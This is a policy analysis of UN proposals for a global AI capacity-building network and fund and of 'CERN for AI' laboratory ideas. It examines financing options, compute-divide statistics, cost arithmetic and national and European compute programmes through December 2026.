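# Should the UN create a global AI research, capacity or compute institution?

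## The UN proposals: a network of centres and a global fund

Since 2023 the United Nations has been considering whether to help poorer countries obtain and use artificial intelligence (AI), and what sort of institution could do so. Much of the discussion is about compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute is expensive, and a few countries hold most of it. This is one part of the "AI divide", the gap between countries that have the compute, data, skills and money to build or adapt AI and those that do not.

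This debate involves three different institutions, and people often defend one with reasons that support only another. A capacity network links existing centres and owns very little. For example, it might match a ministry that needs trainers or computing time with a university that has some to spare. A global fund collects money and donated resources and spends them on countries that could not otherwise pay. A joint laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics centre, would employ researchers and run its own large machines. UN bodies have proposed the network and the fund but not the laboratory, although one phrase in their documents could be read as proposing it.

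### What the Advisory Body recommended

Both proposals come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The body's 39 experts served in a personal capacity and reached a majority consensus, though not every member endorsed every point. The network is the fourth of the report's seven recommendations, and the fund is the fifth.

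Under recommendation 4, a set of centres affiliated with the UN would make expertise, compute and training data available to people who lack them. The network would first connect the regional and global training programmes that now run separately. It would teach public officials how to govern AI. Researchers and social entrepreneurs in places short of compute could use shared compute, under agreed protocols, to train or adjust models for local purposes. They could also test their ideas in controlled environments called "sandboxes". Online courses would serve students and officials, and a fellowship scheme would place promising people in universities or technology companies. The Advisory Body wanted at least one or two centres in each region of the world, with a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to arrange access between them.

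Most of the compute in this plan would be spare capacity on clusters that others own. Operators build large clusters for peak demand, so some machines lie idle at other times, and the Advisory Body suggested sharing those hours. It acknowledged that different hardware does not work together easily, that demanding jobs are hard to schedule, and that owners will want to keep priority for urgent work such as weather forecasting. Borrowers would get compute only when the owners can spare it, which may be enough for a research project but is less suitable for a hospital that needs a service every day.

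Here the Advisory Body wrote of a "distributed-CERN" for AI, which suggests a joint laboratory. But the next paragraph describes the network as a catalyst for national and regional efforts and "not as a concentrator of hardware, talent and data", whereas a joint laboratory's purpose is more or less to concentrate those things.

Recommendation 5 would give the network something to spend. An independently governed fund would take money and in-kind contributions (computing time, software, staff) from public and private sources and pass them on, partly through the network. The Advisory Body listed five uses:

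- shared computing for developers whose countries have too little and cannot buy it
- sandboxes and testing tools
- governance and safety methods that any country could adopt
- data sets, and research into combining data with models for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals
- a library of models and curated data

Its examples are modest. One is a small or medium-sized model that could train farmers in their own language. It would run on shared machines, whose users would pay fees towards upkeep. Another is high-quality data for fields where no company has a commercial reason to collect it.

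The Advisory Body said the fund's aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide", not to guarantee access to compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to acquire. It added that the answer "may not always be more compute". Critics are therefore right that a UN fund could never buy a frontier supercomputer, but the proposal did not set out to do so. Some supporters, meanwhile, claim too much for the fund. The Advisory Body encouraged this by suggesting that wider access to development and testing infrastructure would ease worries about power in the hands of a few technology companies. Providing a minimum level of access would do little to limit those companies' power.

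In a survey included in the Advisory Body's report, about 70 experts rated from 1 to 5 how much various obstacles hold poorer countries back. Weak technological and communications infrastructure averaged 4.46, lack of compute 4.44, the loss of trained people to other countries 4.37, and lack of access to existing models 3.93. These ratings are opinions, not measured effects, but if they are roughly right, a fund that bought only chips would leave equally serious obstacles in place.

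### From a fund to "financing options"

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, their agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024, the same month the Advisory Body published its report. They did not create the fund. In the paragraph on AI financing, which appears on the UN tracking page *Objective 5.9*, they stressed investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". They also asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that take the Advisory Body's recommendation into account and complement existing UN funding mechanisms.

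This left very little of recommendation 5. The experts had asked for an institution with its own governance, but governments agreed only to receive a list of ideas. The word "voluntary" also ruled out assessed contributions, the dues that states owe as UN members. The commitment didn't require anyone to contribute money, and the tracking page marks it as completed because the Secretary-General delivered his report before the deadline of 25 September 2025.

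### Five tiers and a minimum

Secretary-General António Guterres submitted the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966) in July 2025. He sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity, reasoning that the kind of funding a country can attract depends on its starting point.

| Tier | Typical position | Likely sources of money |
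|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and connectivity, little expertise, usually no national strategy | Domestic revenue, philanthropy, aid |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | A strategy, basic compute in universities or government, first pilot projects | Much as for tier 0 |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or mid-sized clusters, new start-ups | Development banks and patient investors, mixed with philanthropy |
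| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use across the economy, access to advanced cloud services | Mixed public and private finance |
| 4, "AI developers" | Builds its own large models | Private equity and debt |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0 countries, with some help for tier 1. Private lenders avoid these countries because the returns are too low for the risk, and Guterres argued that the market is unlikely to fill the gap by itself. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states had no national AI strategy, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries.

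To leave tier 0, a country needs what the report calls "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This consists of basic skills, compute, data and models, a national strategy and some international collaboration. Officials could then test AI in public services, regulators could write rules for technology they had used themselves, and universities might keep more of their graduates in the country. For compute, the report recommends starting with a small local facility and renting cloud services to supplement it. Guterres expected the minimum to be similar in size across countries, at least at first, but did not say how large it would be. The report gives no number of chips, hours of computing time or cost per country, so readers cannot check the total against the need.

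That total is an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, which would move a "cohort" of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years and help some of them towards tier 2. The report also does not specify how many countries make up a cohort. By the UN's count, 92 member states belong to at least one of three vulnerable groups: the least developed, the landlocked developing and the small island developing states. Divided evenly among them, the commitment would come to about $11 million to $33 million each. For comparison, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a language model. Each country's share could pay for training courses, a small cluster, cloud credits and some data collection, but it would not pay for a national model of any size. A smaller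 cohort would leave more money for each country.

Other AI funding has been announced. The Global AI Summit on Africa resolved in 2025 to establish a $60 billion fund, and the European Union announced €200 billion of AI investment. Guterres noted that several such announcements did not identify where the money would come from, though the UN fund has no identified source of money either. He also noted that even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing. This seems to be the best argument for a global fund rather than more regional ones.

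### Borrowed designs

An administrative agent would look after the money, and a steering committee would guide its use. Donors, UN bodies and other interested parties, including representatives of the countries receiving help, would sit on the committee. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and a separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a voice. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions, and it would close once it had met its goals.

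Much of this proposal follows the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 in over 100 countries. In each country, the fund works with a coordinating body that designs and runs the programmes. A panel of outside experts reviews the proposals, further payments depend on meeting targets, and an independent inspector general monitors the spending. Guterres suggested copying this arrangement, with AI capacity milestones in place of health targets.

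The milestones are the weak point, because progress in AI is harder to measure than the number of people a health programme has on treatment. The AI report's closest thing to a worked example is about debt relief, where a country might have to set up minimum compute, train a given number of professionals or write a national strategy by a certain date. A government could do all three and still have no AI system that anyone uses. Guterres recommended an annual public report on changes in AI use and their effects on development, which would help if payments depended on those effects and not only on milestones that are easier to count.

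The second model is the vaccine bond. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges, and the proceeds go immediately to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. The donors' payments then repay the bondholders. Bonds of this kind nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. "AI development bonds" would raise money for data centres and training programmes in the same way.

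But a bond only brings forward money that donors have already made a binding promise to pay. Guterres thought the model particularly suitable for data centres, with a longer horizon than for vaccines, yet the Advisory Body had warned that compute capacity can become outmoded quickly. Donors could still be paying for chips years after a country had discarded them. Buildings, power supply and training would suit long-term borrowing better.

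Guterres also proposed two things that need much less money and don't have to wait for the fund. One is a platform to coordinate everyone who already pays for AI projects in poorer countries, which would finance nothing itself. Donors would keep control of their own budgets but agree on common goals, compare plans each quarter, share a list of projects ready for investment and measure results in the same way. The other is a matching service for in-kind contributions. Companies would supply computing credits or courses at cost, or below the market rate, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". That is closer to a business arrangement than a gift, and a recipient would want to know what happens when the credits run out.

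### Where $3 billion would come from

Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding. The most specific new idea is for a group of large technology platforms to donate a share of the value of "relevant technology transactions", for example 0.01 to 0.05 per cent. Guterres rightly described such fractions as virtually imperceptible to customers or shareholders, but raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at 0.05 per cent, or $30 trillion at 0.01 per cent.

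Whether that is realistic depends on what counts as a transaction, which the report does not define. If transactions are a company's own sales, a firm with annual revenue of $300 billion would give $150 million a year at the higher rate and $30 million at the lower. Raising $3 billion in a single year would take 20 firms of that size at the higher rate or 100 at the lower. Raising it over four years would take 5 or 25. If transactions include every payment that passes through a platform, the base is far larger, but the companies would be giving away part of other people's money and would probably want to charge for it.

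The report's precedent is the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. According to the United Nations, the charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006. Guterres called it successful, and it may well be for health programmes, but it is a discouraging precedent for the AI fund. The charge has raised roughly $130 million a year, and at that rate $3 billion would take about 23 years. Even the smallest version of the AI fund, $1 billion over four years, would need $250 million a year, nearly twice as much. Governments also impose ticket charges by law, whereas the technology contribution would be a donation that any company could decline while its competitors paid.

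The remaining ideas are less substantial. Cryptocurrency exchanges could make a similar voluntary contribution. Development banks could lend alongside the fund. Creditor governments could cancel a country's debts if it spent an equivalent sum on AI. This would add no money to the fund, and it would push a poor country to spend on AI instead of something else it might have chosen.

### What exists in December 2026

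The network exists, and the Saudi newspaper Okaz traces it to cooperation between Kenya, the Saudi data and AI authority and a research centre in Riyadh that works under the auspices of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The two countries made a joint call during the General Assembly, and by the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*.

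The formal launch took place in Geneva on 5 July 2026. Zong (2026), in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, lists the signatories of the cooperation framework as institutions from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal and Viet Nam, plus the African Union, and counts 19 countries and nearly 30 centres and organisations in the whole network. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* instead reports that representatives of 19 countries and organisations signed. Four of the countries on the February list (Rwanda, Slovakia, South Africa, and Trinidad and Tobago) are not among Zong's signatories, though their institutions may simply not have signed by that day. No list includes an institution from the United States.

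Sources also differ on who deserves credit for the work. Okaz credits Riyadh and Nairobi. Zong, in an account published by Fudan University in Shanghai, describes Fudan's own centre as leading the core preparations, including plans for the interim secretariat and the drafting of the operating rules. Both versions may be accurate, since starting an initiative and writing its rules are different jobs. Writing the rules probably matters more in the long run for a network without much money.

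There is little evidence that the members share any compute. HIIG (2026), the Berlin institute that the German foreign ministry nominated, stated that members pool computing capacity, expertise, data sets and models. But it also described an "early, constitutive phase", and its own contribution is research expertise and training for local experts. The Shanghai government wrote that the network "will" promote open computing infrastructure. Zong mentions an "offer sheet", presumably a list of what each member can provide, but does not give its contents. None of these accounts names a machine, an amount of computing time or a researcher who has used shared compute. For now the network looks like a group of universities and institutes with a signed framework and plans for training, and the compute part of recommendation 4 is still an intention.

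The fund is at an earlier stage. At the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, Guterres promised to begin consultations soon on a "Global Fund for AI Capacity Development". In New Delhi the following February, he set a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range, and said this was less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance* reports that he said he would urge the General Assembly to establish the fund. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he said he would soon present recommendations for it and asked governments for their support, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026).

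By early December 2026, neither such recommendations nor a pledge from any government, company or foundation had become public, though an unpublished draft or a private promise could exist. But a report carried by allAfrica (2026) on Guterres's speech at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November described the fund only as something he "has proposed". He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor will decide whether to take the proposal to the General Assembly.

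## The compute divide and the ways to narrow it

The Global Fund for AI is worth paying for only if poorer countries are seriously short of compute and neither markets nor existing public programmes will supply it. Both conditions are true of the poorest countries but much less true of India, Brazil or Kazakhstan. Treating "developing countries" as a single group makes this difference easy to miss.

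### Ways of counting compute

According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, no developing country hosts any of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models, and only one African country appears in the top 300. These figures come from the TOP500, a ranking of the fastest supercomputers. In a footnote, the Advisory Body calls the ranking a proxy, because most of the clusters have no GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) and are of limited use for advanced AI. The claim about the top 100 also seems too strong as worded. The UN normally counts China and Brazil as developing countries, and in June 2024 China's Sunway TaihuLight was in the top 20 and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras had a GPU machine in the top 100.

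High-income countries had 97 per cent of the computing capacity on the TOP500 list of supercomputers in June 2025, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. Low- and middle-income countries other than China had 1 per cent, although 65 per cent of the world's people live in them. Sub-Saharan Africa had no machine on the list. Entry is voluntary, so many company clusters are missing, and Chinese operators have mostly stopped submitting results, but these flaws are too small to explain the gap. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, used the same ranking in its 2025 technology report, so its figures do not independently confirm the World Bank's.

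*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) instead counts the places where anyone can rent AI chips, using a census of the regions in which the largest cloud companies operate. Countries in the "Compute North" host chips suited to training models, those in the "Compute South" host chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Deserts" have no public cloud AI chips. TIME reported that the census found GPUs for hire in only 30 countries.

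The same researchers repeated the census in 2025 and found AI computing hubs in 32 countries, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Of the 132 hubs, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Digitpatrox's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that South Africa was the only host in Africa and Brazil the only one in South America. The census leaves out national supercomputers, private clusters and small local providers, so a country classed as a "desert" may still have some chips. It also counts small and enormous hubs equally.

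The research group Epoch AI used customs records to estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Smuggling makes these records unreliable for some countries. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

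Inventories of large sites show a similar divide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about 75 per cent of the performance in its data set to the United States and 15 per cent to China, but the data set covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. A newer inventory, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, covers an estimated 44 per cent of the total at 86 sites. Both are much more informative about the largest computing sites than the smallest. A university cluster of 20 chips would make no visible difference to either inventory, but it would matter a great deal in a country with no other machines.

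All these figures show where chips are, not who controls them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between the compute on a country's territory and the nationality of the companies that own it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes a similar distinction, and adds that neither a local headquarters nor a local site proves that the government has control. If an American company built a data centre in Kenya, Kenya would no longer count as a compute desert, but the ownership figures would hardly change.

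A country can use chips without hosting them. A Kenyan researcher can rent a machine in Frankfurt, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that even most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Cloud purchases may therefore be the best evidence of the compute divide. The World Bank estimates that 84 per cent of US cloud exports in 2023 went to high-income countries, 14 per cent to upper-middle-income countries, 2 per cent to lower-middle-income countries and, after rounding, 0 per cent to low-income countries. The trade statistics omit very small flows and include ordinary cloud services as well as AI. Still, the United States supplies 87 per cent of the world's cloud exports, so the poorest countries can't be renting much of the compute they lack at home.

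### What $3 billion would buy

Dividing $3 billion equally among the 92 vulnerable states would give each about $33 million, or about $8 million a year over four years. AI chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). This is consistent with the World Bank's 2024 price of $30,000 to $40,000 for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The World Bank also quotes $98 an hour to rent an H100 machine from Amazon's cloud service. It says the machine has one chip, but the one Amazon sold at that price had eight, which makes the price about $12 an hour per chip. Specialist providers charged far less in 2025, often $2 to $3 an hour per chip.

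| One country's share | Price | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| All $33 million spent on chips | $30,000–40,000 each | 800 to 1,100 chips |
| $8 million a year on Amazon's cloud | $98 an hour for eight chips | About 75 chips, running all year |
| $8 million a year with a cheaper provider | $2–3 an hour per chip | About 300 to 460 chips, running all year |

The purchase figure is too high because it leaves no money for servers, networking, a building, electricity or staff. If those took half the money, the country could buy 400 to 550 chips.

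This is tiny by frontier standards. In March 2025, the leading system in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and hardware worth $7 billion. All 92 countries together could have bought less than half of it, and one country's share would have covered about half a per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It also reports that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, so $3 billion is about one day's spending.

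But the fund is meant to provide a minimum, and its budget looks more adequate for that. At Amazon's price, $8 million buys about 650,000 hours on an H100. Meta reported using 1.7 million hours on the older A100 chip to train the largest version of Llama 2, its 2023 language model. An H100 is about three times as fast, so a year's funding would just about cover one such training run, with nothing left for data, staff or the failed attempts that usually come first.

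That would be a poor use of the money, because Llama 2 is free to download.

### Borrowed models and rented machines

Llama 2 is an "open-weight" model, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters for others to run and adapt. Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it. The version above has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit in the memory of two H100s. If each pair of chips can produce 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second across all its users, the 75 rented chips could produce about 3 billion tokens a day, or 6 million answers of 500 tokens. This rough estimate assumes full use around the clock. Even at a tenth of that output, a small country could run an advice service for farmers or clinics.

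The argument from open-weight models is strong, at least against the idea that every country needs a large cluster. Guterres accepted much of it in the United Nations report on financing, which recommends adapting existing models over building new ones. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also cites estimates that the price-performance of GPUs doubles about every two years and that the compute needed for a given result in image classification halves every nine months. These gains can help poor countries reach a useful minimum, but they are not a reason to expect those countries to catch up with the leaders, because the richest developers use the same gains to move further ahead.

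A country that uses open-weight models still has other costs. A model may handle its languages badly, and improving it takes text, speech and people who can judge the results. The country also needs computing power to run the model. It can rent this from a cloud provider instead of building a national data centre, and there is good evidence that building at home saves little. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled trade in compute among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent. Hardware makes up most of the cost, and every country pays roughly the world price for it. Small differences in regulation, financing or trust can cancel out the benefit of cheap electricity.

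Some African entrepreneurs say distant machines are not good enough. Shikoh Gitau's company Qhala builds language models for African languages and rents servers far from Kenya. "Proximity is essential," Gitau said, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide*. Distance matters for live speech or controlling equipment, where a delay spoils the service, but much less for training, which can run overnight on another continent. For many users, the harder problems are probably the price, paying in foreign currency, and laws that keep health or tax records inside the country.

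Dependence is a more serious objection. A discussion reported by Duke University concluded that countries relying on other people's infrastructure lose bargaining power over price and access. Researchers who can't afford compute also can't test or audit the systems their governments buy. Technology companies now sell "sovereign AI" packages to governments worried about dependence. Stanford University's HAI institute surveyed those from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that the packages can increase domestic control but often change the form of dependence instead of removing it.

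A small national cluster does not remove this dependence either, since the chips, software and spare parts still come from abroad. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies where it depends on others, buys from several suppliers and insists on being able to move its systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it. This seems right for most of the 92 states, and it supports the UN's own approach of combining a small local facility with rented cloud.

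### When chips are not the main shortage

The Advisory Body wrote that "without talent and data, compute alone is of no value". Its example of missing data was health care, where about half of the leading data sets trace back to a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. A hospital in Malawi with ample computing time could still have little training data that resembles its own patients. The Advisory Body also considered reliable electricity and internet access a precondition for AI capability in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

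The World Bank is similarly cautious about building data centres. To cover its costs, it says, a data centre needs stable and affordable power, good connections, maintenance skills and enough local customers. Without these, a government may end up with costly equipment that few people use. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) modelled large commercial data centres and found that the wait for power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. Those projects are much bigger than what the UN has in mind, but a ministry with 400 chips and daily power cuts faces a similar problem.

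Compute still matters, but countries' other needs weaken the case for donating chips and strengthen the case for a fund that can pay for a cable, a generator or a data team, depending on what a country lacks.

### How far markets reach

Commercial cloud services are spreading, but mainly to countries with customers who can pay. US cloud exports grew by 23 per cent a year from 2006 to 2023, according to the World Bank. Among developing regions, Latin America and the Caribbean bought the most and had the fastest growth after 2019. Brazil and Mexico together bought a third of US cloud exports to developing countries. Brazilian start-ups may find the cloud expensive, but providers want their business. The poorest countries have too few paying customers to attract a data centre, and without reliable connections and local skills, they gain new ones slowly.

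Chips are also in short supply in 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes production as a binding limit and warns that rising costs could price out researchers and scientists. If American universities struggle to compete with technology companies for chips, a small ministry with a one-off grant will be far down the queue. A pooled fund could at least place larger orders, but whatever it buys will be a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

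Governments can also subsidise renting compute. South Korea has given start-ups cloud vouchers worth up to $33,000, and several Chinese cities have promised vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000. The World Bank thinks such schemes help in the short term but are expensive to sustain, and that strict eligibility rules tend to favour established firms and prestigious universities. A global programme of computing credits would also tend to favour established applicants, since those who already have some compute usually write the best applications.

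### What public programmes have delivered

**Africa.** The African fund declared in Kigali in April 2025 is the largest promise to poor countries, and was to draw on public, private and philanthropic money. Its $60 billion target is 20 times the UN's, but the declaration did not bind anyone to pay. Three months later, the United Nations report that warned about funds with no named source of money listed the African fund among announcements of which "many aspects remain preliminary". Until someone pays into it, the African fund does not weaken the case for a global one.

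**India.** India has made more progress. In March 2024 its cabinet approved a national AI programme of about $1.25 billion over five years, including at least 10,000 GPUs for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. The government invited private data centres to offer chips at agreed prices and paid part of the users' bills, rather than building one giant machine. By late 2025 it reported about 38,000 GPUs on offer, almost four times its target, at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. The 38,000 figure does not show how many chips were in use or how much useful work they produced. Other countries could copy the method, but India could bargain with many domestic suppliers, and most of the 92 vulnerable states have few or none.

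**Brazil.** Brazil's AI plan, published in July 2024, promised 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years and a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world. By June 2025 Brazil had nine machines in the TOP500, according to the World Bank, but the largest belong to Petrobras and did not come from the plan. The top-five machine was still only planned. The money is substantial for a country of Brazil's size, and Brazil's main need is to carry out the plan.

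By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres that give start-ups and researchers technical help and access to public supercomputers. The programme moved quickly partly because it built on existing machines and institutions. The European Commission also proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and set aside €20 billion for them within its €200 billion investment plan. Private companies said they would invest €150 billion of that €200 billion. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in the gigafactories.

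Europe offers good evidence that countries can share a supercomputer. In *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP*, the computer scientist Raffel compared about 80 public AI clusters with the size of their hosts' economies. Richer countries generally had more compute, but Finland had far more than expected for the size of its economy. It hosts LUMI, a supercomputer that the EU and a group of European countries paid for together. The partners had money, reliable networks and a common legal framework, and a similar group of very poor states would need outside help with all three.

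**The United States.** In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics compute, data and models. A pilot began in January 2024, with government agencies and technology companies contributing computing time and other resources. By 2025 it had supported several hundred projects, though Congress had not provided the full sum. The pilot is probably the closest working precedent for the UN's plan to match in-kind contributions with users. It suggests that donated compute can support a good deal of research when a capable agency handles the applications, but also that donations may replace the permanent budget they were meant to precede.

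The Indian, Brazilian, European and American programmes were designed mainly for their own researchers and companies, so a university in Haiti would gain little directly even if they delivered everything they announced. The United Nations count of 48 vulnerable states outside the reach of the African fund therefore matters more than the size of any announcement. However, only 10 of the 48 are among the least developed countries. The other 38 qualify because they are landlocked or small islands, which is a loose guide to need. The UN's list of small island developing states includes Singapore, one of the world's leading AI countries, and its landlocked group includes Kazakhstan, which already contributes to the UN's new network of centres.

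Dividing the money by 92 therefore understates what a targeted fund could do. If only the 44 states the UN classed as least developed in 2025 shared the $3 billion, each would receive about $68 million, twice the figure in the worked example. The United Nations report also warns that as AI funds multiply, they could duplicate each other's administration, compete for the same donors and pay for pilot projects that nobody expands. A global fund would add to that problem if it spread its money widely, and could best avoid it by concentrating on very poor countries that no other programme reaches.

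## A joint international laboratory: the "CERN for AI" idea

The network and the fund would help countries use AI that others have built. Supporters of a joint laboratory want several states to do the research themselves, with shared staff and machines. They usually point to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, as proof that states can do this.

### What CERN is

Twelve European states founded CERN, a laboratory in Geneva, in 1954 to study the particles that make up matter. Around 2018, it had 22 member countries, an annual budget of 1.15 billion Swiss francs (about $1.2 billion), some 2,600 staff and more than 12,000 users, according to a survey of European AI policy (Stix, 2021). Membership has since grown to 25. Each member pays roughly in proportion to its national income, and most of the scientists who use CERN remain employees of their own universities.

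The money pays for equipment that no university could buy, above all the Large Hadron Collider. This 27-kilometre ring produces 40 million particle collisions a second, according to Swissinfo's *At CERN, AI will drive future discoveries*. Under its founding convention, CERN does no military work and must make its results generally available.

In the late 2010s, European AI researchers needed machines that were becoming too expensive for universities, and companies were hiring their colleagues. A shared laboratory seemed to solve both problems, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, was the obvious one to name it after.

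### From a speech in Geneva to a European laboratory

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, first publicly proposed a CERN for AI at the 2017 AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to GCSP, a security policy centre there. The UN's telecommunications agency runs the summit, but the plan Stix describes was for a European organisation funded by most EU countries. Marcus argued that the organisation could share its results with the world, bring many disciplines together and fund ambitious basic research.

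Two open letters followed in 2018. In one, machine learning researchers called for a European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), because they thought Europe's good research centres were too scattered. In the other, a broader group with more than 1,900 supporters called for a Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe (CLAIRE), which would cover every branch of AI and emphasise trustworthiness. According to Stix, the two groups agreed to press together for shared computing "at Google scale". Both continued as networks of existing laboratories and never got computing on that scale.

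The next campaign was more ambitious. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that published *CERN for AI*, wanted Europe to build its own frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) for the sake of its economy, security and independence. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) set out a blueprint for the institution. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already adopted the slogan "CERN for AI". The Centre for Future Generations estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would probably take 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two Blackwell chips. At the World Bank's price for Blackwells, the chips alone would cost $12 billion to $16 billion, or at least ten years of CERN's budget.

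In November 2025, the Commission launched something much smaller, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a "virtual institute" that coordinates computing time, data and funding for scientists who use AI. Its pilot phase received roughly €100 million. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two of CLAIRE's founders, still wanted a single research centre. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), they argued that distributed computing investments were not enough and warned against diluting or repackaging the CERN idea.

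On 2 December 2026, the European Commission, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a research laboratory that will pool public compute and private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes EFAI as a non-profit project with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

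EFAI is the first joint AI laboratory to be promised substantial funding, but it is much smaller than the Brussels campaign envisaged. Private commitments total €160 million a year, less than a fifth of CERN's budget. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, also reports 100 million GPU hours a year. If that is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with 400,000 in the campaign's estimate. Telecompaper says the laboratory will work on frontier models, while Le Fil IA mentions new AI architectures, such as models of the physical world. The budget suits experiments with new architectures much better than training the largest models. The EU plans to spend far more, €10 billion, on seven AI gigafactories, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

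### Four purposes under one name

People who agree that the world needs a CERN for AI may want different things from it. In its invitation to a debate on the subject, GCSP asked whether the aim was frontier models, socially useful applications, or basic and safety research, and whether the result should be one building, a network or a way of sharing money.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, separate four versions by purpose.

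| Version | What it would do | Closest example | UN involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared compute | Give researchers time on large machines for any big AI project | RAISE; ICAIN, a computing network that Switzerland launched | The Advisory Body hoped ICAIN would help start its capacity network |
| AI for public goods | Build AI for medicine, clean energy or development | None on CERN's scale | The proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for small projects of this kind |
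| Safety research | Study how to understand and control AI systems | The "AI Safety Project", proposed in 2023 | None proposed |
| Frontier AI | Train the most advanced models safely and share the benefits | The Brussels campaign; MAGIC, proposed in 2023 | A distant possibility in the Advisory Body's report |

So the UN has a role mainly where the laboratory is least like CERN, though the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence did consider larger institutions. Its terms of reference included considering a new international agency, but it decided not to recommend one. After its consultations, it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, and that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". It thought CERN was a better comparison for AI than the old idea of pooling nuclear fuel, which "did not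 work out as planned", but that AI needs a more distributed approach than experimental physics does.

The Advisory Body did suggest that if governments ever need enforceable "red lines" for AI, the agreement setting them might include "formal CERN-like commitments" to pool research and share the benefits. This resembles the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members accept nuclear inspections and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. A country would give up some freedom to develop AI in return for access to the joint laboratory's work.

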